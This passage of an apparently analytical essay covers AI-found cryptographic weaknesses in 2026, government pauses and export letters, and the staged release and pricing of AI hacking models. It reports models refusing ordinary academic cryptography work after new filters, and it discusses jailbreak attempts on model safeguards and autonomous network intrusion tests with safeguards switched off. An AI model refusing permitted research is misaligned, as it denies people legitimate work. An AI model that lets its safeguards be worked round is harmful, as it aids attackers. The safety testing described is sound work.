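Ten days later, Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter didn't bar Americans, but Anthropic couldn't reliably tell its customers' nationalities, so it shut the models off for everyone. Commerce used a procedure that lets it privately inform a company that a licence requirement applies immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the department had often used such letters to block chip sales to particular customers in China, but never on this scale.

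Lawyers disagreed about whether the letter was valid. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review was more sceptical. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a short list of countries, but applied to foreigners from every country. It also treated access to a model as a "release" of technology, although customers see only the model's answers, not its weights. Commerce could reply that a rival can train a copy on enough of those answers. An expert quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* said export laws are "not a roving license to ban unsafe products".

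A customer, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June. The government let selected partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). That made the lawsuit much less urgent and left the theory unsettled.

A code-breaking service could receive the same kind of letter, and its owner might have to stop selling months before a judge ruled on it. A publisher would have no service to shut down. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work after a developer publishes a model, but only at certain chokepoints. Officials can control the expensive chips that large AI models need, but a fast factoring program might run on a laptop.

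The voluntary framework has also become less voluntary in practice. The Center for American Progress calls it a de facto licensing system, because companies now know what Commerce can do to them. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, since the administration had not published it.

### New rules for AI code-breaking?

In December 2026, days after warning the public about weaknesses in current encryption, the NSA was considering restrictions on how AI companies search for other weaknesses. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) carries a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources. Under the proposals, people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, commercial customers would be less able to find weaknesses, and the NSA would see important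 discoveries first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the agency's request.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat* (2026) reports that the agency had already directed the companies to limit their research, and says the agency's legal authority to do so is unclear. The government often requires clearances for its own contractors, but it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Export rules might justify keeping some findings from foreign employees. A requirement to get permission before publishing would closely resemble the scheme Bernstein challenged. A rule about who may *run* code-breaking experiments would be easier to defend, since the government could argue that it restricts conduct, not speech.

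The companies may act before a rule requires them to. *Anthropic bars Claude from being used to crack encryption* (CBS News, 2026) reports that on 8 December Anthropic barred customers from using Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used encryption. The policy, which the cryptographer Paul Grubbs quotes in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026), also forbids work on the mathematical problems that encryption relies on. Anthropic concedes that its filters may block some legitimate number theory. It expects the filters to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, but cryptographers probably account for a large share of the affected sessions.

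A private company can generally refuse such work without violating the First Amendment, which restrains only the government. But in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. A researcher who sued would have to show that the NSA had coerced Anthropic. The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make these decisions, but his company's joint statement with Anthropic cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

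Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, makes a similar objection, warning that restrictions could leave Americans more exposed to attack. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, answers that governments have restricted this kind of mathematics for decades and largely can, though he expects a pause to gain only a few months to a year or two. Mowshowitz is right about three American companies that want to stay on good terms with Washington, but Soghoian has the better argument about a laboratory in China or a mathematician working alone. As Reuters describes them, the proposals are aimed at AI companies and their customers, so someone who found a fast factoring method with pencil and paper could still publish it immediately.

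## What did the finders of code-breaking methods do in 2026?

Three of the code-breaking discoveries of 2026 came from AI companies using their own models. In July Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that nobody yet relied on. In November it published a theoretical attack on the lattice encryption that is replacing RSA. Anthropic and OpenAI had also found weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet today, and kept the details to themselves. Neither company sold a broken key or access to a method, but whom they told first and how much they published varied greatly across the three discoveries.

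### HAWK

HAWK was a candidate to become a US standard for post-quantum signatures and had survived two years of expert review. Its public key is a disguised version of a square grid of points in about a thousand dimensions, and its private key shows how to undo the disguise. HAWK's signatures were less than a quarter of the size of ML-DSA's, so it might have eased the shortage of space that makes new website certificates awkward.

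On 28 July 2026, Anthropic described an attack that effectively halves the strength of a HAWK key in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. One researcher and the model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000 in usage costs. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each lost bit halves the attacker's work. Breaking a key reduced from 128 bits to 64 would take about a thousandth of the work of factoring RSA-260, if RSA-260's 74-bit rating is right.

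HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to Ivezic. It had no users, so nobody had to replace a key and a private warning would have protected no one. The 2022 attack on SIKE was harmless for the same reason.

A price schedule would have worked badly here. No HAWK key was worth buying in July, but if NIST had adopted HAWK, millions of keys might have been worth buying a few years later. A seller would have had a reason to keep quiet until then, and an intelligence agency might have paid her to.

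### The lattice papers

ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main standards people are migrating to, are also based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly speaking, an attacker has to find an unusually short step from one point to another when the public key gives only long ones. To keep keys small, the designers used *structured* lattices, whose repeating patterns let a fairly short list of numbers describe the whole grid. Cryptographers have long worried that an attacker could exploit these patterns.

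On 30 November Anthropic published four papers of results found by an unreleased version of Claude. One gives a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems in *quasi-polynomial* time. The work grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, but far more slowly than if it doubled with every few dimensions added.

An algorithm like this can be a great theoretical advance and still be useless. As an invented example, suppose an old method takes 2^(0.3n) steps on a lattice with n dimensions, and a new one takes 2^((log2 n)^3). With 512 dimensions, the old method needs about 2^154 steps and the new one 2^729. The new method needs fewer steps only above about 7,000 dimensions, where both need far too many to run. Anthropic's algorithm has the same problem. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that it would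 need far more than 2^1000 operations against even the weakest version of the standards. The other three papers support the security of lattice encryption.

Anthropic had shown drafts to the US government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a newly formed panel of outside cryptographers. The panel published its assessment the same evening as the papers. It found no new attack for ordinary computers, and no quantum improvement against less structured lattices. It expected researchers to make the algorithm more efficient, but could not say whether they would ever make it practical. It advised people to keep migrating, to choose the highest security level their systems support, and to combine schemes based on different mathematics so that one discovery can't break everything. Anthropic also published proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

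A drawback of the private review was that word got out, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. On 25 November Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain the AI companies were holding back cryptographic "bombshells". Mowshowitz thinks much of the early talk came from people misreading that post. Some people on social media falsely claimed that RSA had been broken, and the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi added to the excitement by posting that he had seen a very significant result, though not one about RSA.

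On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, who founded the cryptocurrency Cardano, wrote that he knew about Anthropic's paper from a briefing, and posted a *hash* of its title. A hash is a fingerprint like the ones SHA-1 produces, and posting one lets people prove later that they knew something without revealing it now. But Hoskinson hadn't mixed random text into the title first, so anyone could hash likely titles until one matched. Somebody posted the title the next morning, about eleven hours before Anthropic published the paper.

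If Anthropic had instead published on the day it finished the papers, no attacker would have gained anything, since nobody can carry out 2^1000 operations. The rumours would have had less time to grow. But the papers would have appeared without independent review, and for a few days frightened readers would have had only Anthropic's word that their encryption was safe. The review was probably worth the leak. A paid service was never possible, because Anthropic couldn't break a single key this way.

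### The warning of 2 December

Two days after the lattice papers, the NSA warned that the AI companies' discoveries posed "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. On the same day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office jointly said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two messages. Both statements would be true of an attack that only a rich state could afford, but the agencies didn't offer that explanation.

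British officials confirmed the undisclosed discovery and also saw no immediate threat. Late that evening, eight technology companies backed the call to migrate. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who works on cryptography, told Newsweek that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, understandably linked the NSA's warning to Anthropic's lattice papers, which had appeared two days earlier. This caused avoidable confusion, because it implied that the NSA was hurrying people towards standards it had just learned to doubt. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, were more careful, pointing out that the NSA had referred to several companies and had not changed its advice on lattice standards. The NSA instead told operators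 to find and remove methods that it doesn't approve for government use, including some that are common in websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies. It did not say that anyone had weakened these methods.

Anthropic and OpenAI cleared this up on Saturday 5 December. They said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lay in the mathematics and had always existed. They were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

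The finders did not name an algorithm, describe a method or give the exact dates of discovery. They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. Like delayed publication, their approach involved no sale, but they set no publication date. Owners of affected keys therefore had neither Jøsang's fixed notice period nor the dated prices of a paid service.

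*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) cites an unnamed US official who said that nobody's bank account was being drained and that people did not need to hoard food. If officials felt they had to mention food, the earlier messages had probably gone badly.

### What reporters learned

By then journalists had their own sources. The Financial Times identified the two companies on 4 December, and on 7 December the New York Times reported that the weakness affects elliptic-curve encryption. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) summarises the New York Times report, in which unnamed sources said that Anthropic had known since at least October, that OpenAI had replicated the finding in November, and that only a weaker version of elliptic-curve encryption was affected. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker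 Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) adds that an attacker would not need a quantum computer.

The word "replicated" is hard to reconcile with the companies' own word, "separately". If OpenAI's researchers had no hint that there was anything to find, Anthropic may have had the method to itself for only a few weeks, and a seller could not have relied on even the first year of a five-year schedule. If they knew that Anthropic had found something, the case is more like that of the French team that matched Google's hidden circuits after Google announced that they existed. Neither company has said which happened.

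### What outsiders guessed

Some outsiders had worked out the likely answer within hours of the warning. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Filippo Valsorda's reasoning from the evening of 2 December. He thought 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than believed. He also inferred that the attack ran on ordinary computers, since a better quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without a much better quantum computer, and nobody had mentioned one.

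In *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, the mathematical consultant Cook (2026) reported a later, more precise rumour that a new algorithm cuts the strength of an elliptic-curve key from half its length in bits to a third. The best published attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps, and the rumoured one would take about 2^85, which is trillions of times fewer. From the energy required, Cook roughly estimated that breaking one key might cost around $100 million, within a range of $10 million to $1 billion.

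September's RSA records can be used to check this. The computing for RSA-260 had a market price of about $400,000. It is rated at 74 bits, 11 fewer than the rumoured attack, which would therefore take 2,048 times as much work and cost about $800 million, near the top of Cook's range. Chips designed for the task would probably lower the price. The estimate is only as reliable as the rumour behind it, but it would explain how officials could see a threat that was significant but not widespread. Justin Drake, the Ethereum researcher, told people with less than $10 million in cryptocurrency that they needed to do nothing for now, and Cook suspects that Drake had made a similar calculation.

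Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, goes further and suspects that the NSA already had the method. In 2015 the agency published a list of algorithms approved for top-secret information that omitted P-256. In December 2026 it still accepted the listed algorithms as a stopgap, so they apparently remained usable despite what the AI companies had found. This is weak evidence, because the NSA would also have dropped P-256 if it had only wanted a larger margin of safety. But if Wang is right, the AI companies reported the flaw to an agency that had been exploiting it, then consulted that agency about when to tell its victims.

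Withholding the algorithm's name achieved little. Valsorda guessed it on the first evening, and a newspaper printed it five days later. The method, which matters much more to an attacker, had not become public by 8 December.

### Bitcoin

Bitcoin signatures use a 256-bit elliptic curve, so investors had to decide what the warning meant for bitcoin. Caputo and colleagues report that cryptocurrencies fell sharply during the week while shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. After the joint statement on Saturday, bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, according to The Rupture Brief, but lost the gain by mid-afternoon. The companies had said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat, but they had not said whether bitcoin's curve was affected.

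A few owners moved their coins instead of selling them. Tsai quotes a report that on 3 December four wallets, untouched since bitcoin's first year, each moved 50 bitcoins to newer kinds of address. Many of the oldest addresses show the public key, while most newer ones show only a hash of it until the owner spends. Each wallet held about $2.2 million at Saturday's prices, well under Drake's $10 million. If Cook's estimate is right, no thief would have paid to attack them, but moving coins is cheap and the owners had no official figure to rely on.

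Anyone who knew on Tuesday what the NSA would announce on Wednesday could have bet against bitcoin. At least some people outside the two companies and the government did know something. Matthew Prince of Cloudflare wrote after the warning that his company had received a briefing and couldn't yet share all the details. The more people the holder of a method warns privately, the more can trade on the warning. Unlike the buyer of a broken key, these traders leave no victim who might complain.

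### The dispute over the pause

All three companies had paused their research at the NSA's request before the public heard anything. Anthropic stopped in October and Google in November, according to the Reuters sources in Geo News. *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026) cites an Axios report that the companies had told officials they were progressing much faster than expected. Some in Washington feared that Chinese spies would steal the results from the companies' computers.

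Mowshowitz supports letting the government decide how to release such discoveries, arguing that somebody has to decide and that officials are the best equipped. Sam Altman of OpenAI also supports this. On 8 December Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed that some dangerous abilities, including breaking encryption, might belong only in government institutions and national laboratories.

This has some merit, because an AI company doesn't know which embassy or power station still depends on a weak key, and a government can at least try to find out. A government can also ask several companies to hold back at the same time, so that none publishes early for fear that a rival will take the credit.

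Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, fears that the NSA could "win the next Crypto War without firing a shot". "Crypto War" refers to the legal fights over encryption in the 1990s. Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate, but he argues that engineers who have to repair the damage need AI models to help them understand an attack, find the systems it affects and test replacements. Colleagues had told him that models were refusing ordinary academic work they would have helped with a few weeks earlier.

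He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions, leaving start-ups and independent researchers with weaker tools. Some academics would move to Europe. Others would join the AI companies and do what amounts to classified research, which the public would hear about only when something went wrong. The NSA denied wanting to slow technology down and said it was helping the companies defend their work against foreign spies, but Grubbs made it clear that he didn't believe this.

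Critics also doubt that a pause can keep anything secret for long. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Nic Carter, a bitcoin investor, expects openly available Chinese models to make the same discoveries six to nine months later, with nobody warning the victims. Mowshowitz guesses closer to twelve months. He concedes that a pause leaves defenders ignorant of what will break next, and that many things might break in quick succession once the work resumes. He would still accept a pause if the consequences of continuing were bad enough.

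The two sides are partly arguing about different decisions, namely when to publish a known attack and whether to forbid people to look for attacks. The government has a reasonable claim to influence when an attack is published, because it can see risks that a company can't. A ban on looking is harder to defend, because researchers who aren't allowed to look for weaknesses can't say which replacement algorithm is safe. Altman himself observed that designing a resistant algorithm involves looking for attacks on it, and that those attacks may work on older algorithms too.

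The NSA is also an odd choice of referee. It defends American systems, but it breaks foreign ones too and benefits each month its targets delay migrating. Anthropic's treatment of the lattice papers is a better model, because outside cryptographers saw the work and published their own verdict. People worried about elliptic curves had only assurances from the companies and governments that were keeping the secret.

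### If the companies had sold it, or published it

If Cook's rumour is right and breaking one 256-bit key costs $100 million in computing, a paid service would have had to charge at least that much. That price alone would have kept out everyone but states and a few very rich buyers. The seller couldn't have lowered it on a timetable without losing money. If the cost halved every 16 months, as it did for DES, it would take nearly nine years to reach $1 million, compared with 20 months in the worked example. The cost of computing, rather than the seller, would have given small owners a long time to prepare.

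The early customers would have been the dangerous ones. A government that lacked the method could have bought a certificate authority's P-256 key and impersonated websites until browsers stopped trusting the key. The public would have learned from the price list which curves were broken, but the NSA could have published that information for free.

Immediate publication would have started the repairs sooner. If Anthropic had published in mid-October and Google had reacted as quickly as it did in December, Chrome's deadline would have fallen in late January instead of mid-March. At $100 million a key, few attackers could have afforded to use the method before that deadline.

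But publication would also have encouraged others to improve the attack. A public contest had quickly beaten Google's hidden quantum circuits, and people might similarly have cut the cost of breaking a key from $100 million to $1 million long before hospitals and factories could respond. If the rumour is wrong and the attack is already cheap, publishing it in October would have let criminals forge certificates for much of the web.

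Outsiders can't tell which of these is true without knowing the cost of an attack. The companies could have published that figure without revealing the method, as Google did for its quantum attack in March. From a similar announcement on 2 December, Drake's small investors would have learned whether they could safely do nothing, and a hospital would have had some idea of whether anyone could afford to attack it. The announcement would also have given rivals a target, but the newspapers gave them one by the following Monday anyway.

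## Do AI companies already sell hacking ability at a falling price?

Anthropic and OpenAI have not said what an attack on elliptic curves would cost, but they publish the prices of their AI models. They sell the models' answers as a service and don't give customers a copy of the models. The best models can find flaws in software and break into computer networks, and the price of any given level of ability falls quickly. But nobody announces the price drops in advance, and they result from competition and better technology rather than a plan to give people time to prepare.

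### How fast the price falls

In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, a newer one did as well for 0.04 cents. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests. They estimate that this price falls about 13-fold a year.

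At that rate the price halves every 3.2 months, close to the three months in the worked example. But the price of a given score falls faster at first, halving about every two months just after a model first reaches that score. Two years later, halving takes more than five months. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a score can briefly charge extra, until competitors catch up. The holder of a secret factoring method would have no competitors at first, so nobody would force her to cut the price that quickly.

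Other estimates differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall in price at 5- to 10-fold a year and cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, adds that AI companies have been making large losses, so investor subsidies may explain part of the fall. The price of answering science questions or solving chess puzzles is also an imperfect guide to the price of hacking.

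### What an attack costs

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has measured the price of hacking more directly. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the median cost as $168, for 15.4 hours of work. The quickest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had a median cost of $429, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

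The institute had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public version from helping attackers. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real attacker would have to get past the safeguards and then past defenders who might notice him and lock him out. The $168 covers only the computing, and a crime would have other costs.

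Still, this ability was never expensive. GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't break into the network, and the first model that succeeded cost a few hundred dollars to use. If attackers could buy that freely, a small firm worth $1,000 to them would be exposed on the same day as a bank. In the worked example, a high opening price protects the small firm for four years. Here the price wouldn't delay an attack, so the firm's safety depends on what the AI companies refuse to sell, and to whom.

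### Four ways to stage a release

The term *staged release* comes from GPT-2, the early language model that OpenAI withheld in February 2019 for fear that people would use it to write fake news. OpenAI staged the release by the model's *strength*, publishing only a small version at first and stronger ones over the next nine months.

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated that another organisation could train its own copy of the full GPT-2 model for about $100,000, and would need at least a couple of months. He thought the time to prepare was valuable. But foreign governments running disinformation campaigns, whom he feared most, could easily afford $100,000, while the small organisations that might have studied defences could not. He did not know whether OpenAI should release the model, and said both choices sounded bad. In August 2019,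 two students at Brown University built a similar model for about $50,000, nearly three months before OpenAI published its own.

A company can instead stage a release by *user*, giving the full model to a few trusted organisations first and to more later. This works only while the company keeps the model on its own computers. Users could download GPT-2, so OpenAI could not control who used each version after publishing it.

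Staging by *safeguards* means letting everyone use the model but blocking dangerous requests, and relaxing the blocks for people who prove they have a good reason. OpenAI tested Astra's safeguards with requests designed to trick the model into helping with attacks. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Someone who keeps trying could still get through. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a person who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and a company can ban a customer who keeps trying.

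The fourth way is by *price*, and no leading AI company seems to use it for safety. One reason is that a company has to recognise a hacking request before it can charge extra for it, and by then it could refuse the request or ask the customer for identification. A customer's identity is better evidence of their intentions than their ability to pay is. A surcharge might still be useful for ambiguous requests, as *Risk Tokens* proposes, but a company that added one would lose customers to a competitor that didn't.

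### Claude Mythos Preview

In March 2026, Fortune (2026) revealed that Anthropic had a new, more powerful model, after the company accidentally exposed data about it. Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, in early April as a staged release. It considered the model too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. The AI Security Institute found that it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

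Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. Most make or maintain widely used software, so when Microsoft fixes a flaw, people outside the programme are also protected if they install the update.

The listed price was $25 per million *tokens* the model read and $125 per million it wrote. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Anthropic also set aside $100 million in free usage for the partners and other participants. Under a price schedule, the earliest buyers pay the most, but here some of the richest companies in the world got much of their early access for free. They would probably have paid a great deal for it. *What if Anthropic Might Have Found a Better Business Model*, which describes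 charging for such previews as "selling the map to the minefield", acknowledges that Anthropic was giving the service away.

The partners found flaws faster than people could fix them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. A partner bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

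Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. People checked 1,752 of these and found that about nine in ten were real and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. One flaw, in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices, would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. A factoring method would allow the same forgery, but wolfSSL's developers could remove this flaw by correcting their code.

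Anthropic had reported 530 of the serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic thinks it probably missed some fixes. But it says that several maintainers were overwhelmed, and that some asked it to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

Power companies, water companies and hospitals were poorly represented among the first partners. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some from those industries. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people, a standard that a county hospital would never meet. It had now admitted about 200 organisations, but thought that hundreds of thousands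 of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools.

On 9 June, about two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that block or limit risky requests. A week earlier it had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other company had developed safeguards good enough for such a release. Fortune notes that the launch came just over a week after Anthropic filed confidentially to go public. The timing doesn't show that money hastened the release, and the safeguards may have been nearly finished. But outsiders had no published timetable to compare the date with.

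Vetted partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions. Both models went offline three days later, when the government ordered their withdrawal, and returned by the start of July. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current version is still available only to approved organisations, at $8 and $40 per million tokens. The price is less than a third of what it was in April, but a criminal still can't get access from Anthropic just by paying.

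### Small steps and large firms

Staging seems more worthwhile now that recent jumps in hacking ability have been large. When most releases were small improvements, an attacker who couldn't get the new model could do nearly as well with the old one, while honest customers had to wait. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding new flaws in real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, though neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

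A modest improvement can also be enough to complete an attack. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps in the AI Security Institute's simulation. The next best model averaged 16 and never reached the end, and an attacker who gets stuck partway may gain nothing.

The objection that early access favours large firms is harder to answer. For two months, Google and Microsoft could use a model that their smaller competitors could not buy. Anthropic chose them because their fixes reach billions of people, which is a sound reason. But Microsoft will not check a water company's own passwords, old machines and badly configured equipment.

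OpenAI has tried to help such organisations with a subsidy. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* describes a six-month programme of free or cheap access, training and technical support. The programme starts in the United States and also covers local governments, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. A subsidy has the opposite effect to a high opening price, because it lets poor defenders in early. But OpenAI announced the programme on the day it released GPT-6 Astra, so the water companies had no head start. They may also find it hard to stop using OpenAI's tools when the six months end.

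### Selling repairs instead of access

Instead of renting out an unusually good model, a company can use it in-house and sell the finished work, such as a list of flaws in a customer's program with a correction for each. The customer then can't trick the model into attacking someone, and competitors see fewer of its answers to learn from. The cypherpunks of 1993 wanted to sell results to keep the method secret, but an AI company can also choose to sell results that are mainly useful for defence.

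Anthropic already sells something close to this with Claude Security, a service that scans a customer's code and suggests fixes. It now runs on Mythos 5.2. In its first three weeks, when it used a weaker model, customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the speed to companies correcting their own code, while open-source projects often depend on volunteers. The 2,100 can't be compared directly with the 75 fixes in open-source software, which were only for serious flaws. But an owner with paid staff can clearly act on a report more easily than a volunteer who gets fifty in a week.

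Finished work can be dangerous too. If a customer submits an open-source program that thousands of other companies use, a report on its flaws gives the customer instructions for attacking those companies. A rule that customers may scan only their own code doesn't help much, because everyone who uses an open-source program has a legitimate reason to check it. The seller could send such reports only to the program's maintainers, but some of them already get more reports than they can handle.

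A company that sells only finished work also has to think of every good use itself. Security researchers with access to a model try things that its maker would not have offered.

### Models that anyone can download

In the worked example, the holder makes the method free after five years. The equivalent for an AI company is releasing a model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards and run the model in private, and the developer can't withdraw it. A company that keeps its weights secret still can't stop a rival from publishing a model that is just as good.

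The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two downloadable Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. For models released through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If Mythos Preview's lead was typical, open models would have matched it between August and November 2026, but the institute warns that its results don't predict whether they can match a jump as large as Mythos Preview's. In July, the institute and its American counterpart found that a later Chinese model, Kimi K3, still trailed the leading American models.

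These models are also cheap. On tasks that both could solve every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. A full-length attempt at the longer network attack cost $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek, but DeepSeek didn't get as far.

Rivals with closed models can catch up even sooner. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI had a model of similar ability within weeks. The reasoning about rediscovery implies that an AI company would have almost no chance of completing a five-year schedule. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and some might release them without safeguards.

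The early months are still useful. If a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix, a software company with enough people can fix many of them in four months. Customers then have to install the fixes, which often takes longer. A lead of a few months is therefore much more useful to Mozilla, whose browser updates itself, than to a hospital whose scanner gets one software update a year.

### What a code-breaker could copy

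The holder of a factoring method could choose her first partners as Anthropic did, starting with the organisations that protect the most other people. For encryption, these would be browser makers and certificate authorities. She could tell them which keys to replace without giving them the method. Mythos Preview found flaws faster than people could repair them, and a fast factoring method would likewise break keys much faster than anyone could replace them.

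A factoring service would find AI companies' safeguards harder to copy. A request to an AI model usually comes with instructions, code and earlier messages, which help the company judge what the customer is doing. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse. A request to a factoring service is just a number, so the service couldn't tell a bank's key from a mathematician's puzzle. A signature would prove that a customer owns a key more reliably than an AI company can guess a customer's intent, but key owners have almost no use for the service.

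An AI model is much more useful to the people it threatens than a broken key, which helps only the attacker even as it gets cheaper. A small company could pay $168 to have a model attack its network, find out how the model got in, and close the gap the same week. As the price falls, more small companies can afford this test. So a falling price helps defenders as well as attackers, though defenders have to find every gap and an attacker needs only one.

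AI companies also release new models every few months, so they can learn from one release before planning the next. Anthropic could see in May that its partners were short of people to fix flaws, then add hospitals and water companies in June. Someone who publishes a factoring method can't change the release afterward, although someone who sells it could pause sales or change the terms if the first few sales went badly.
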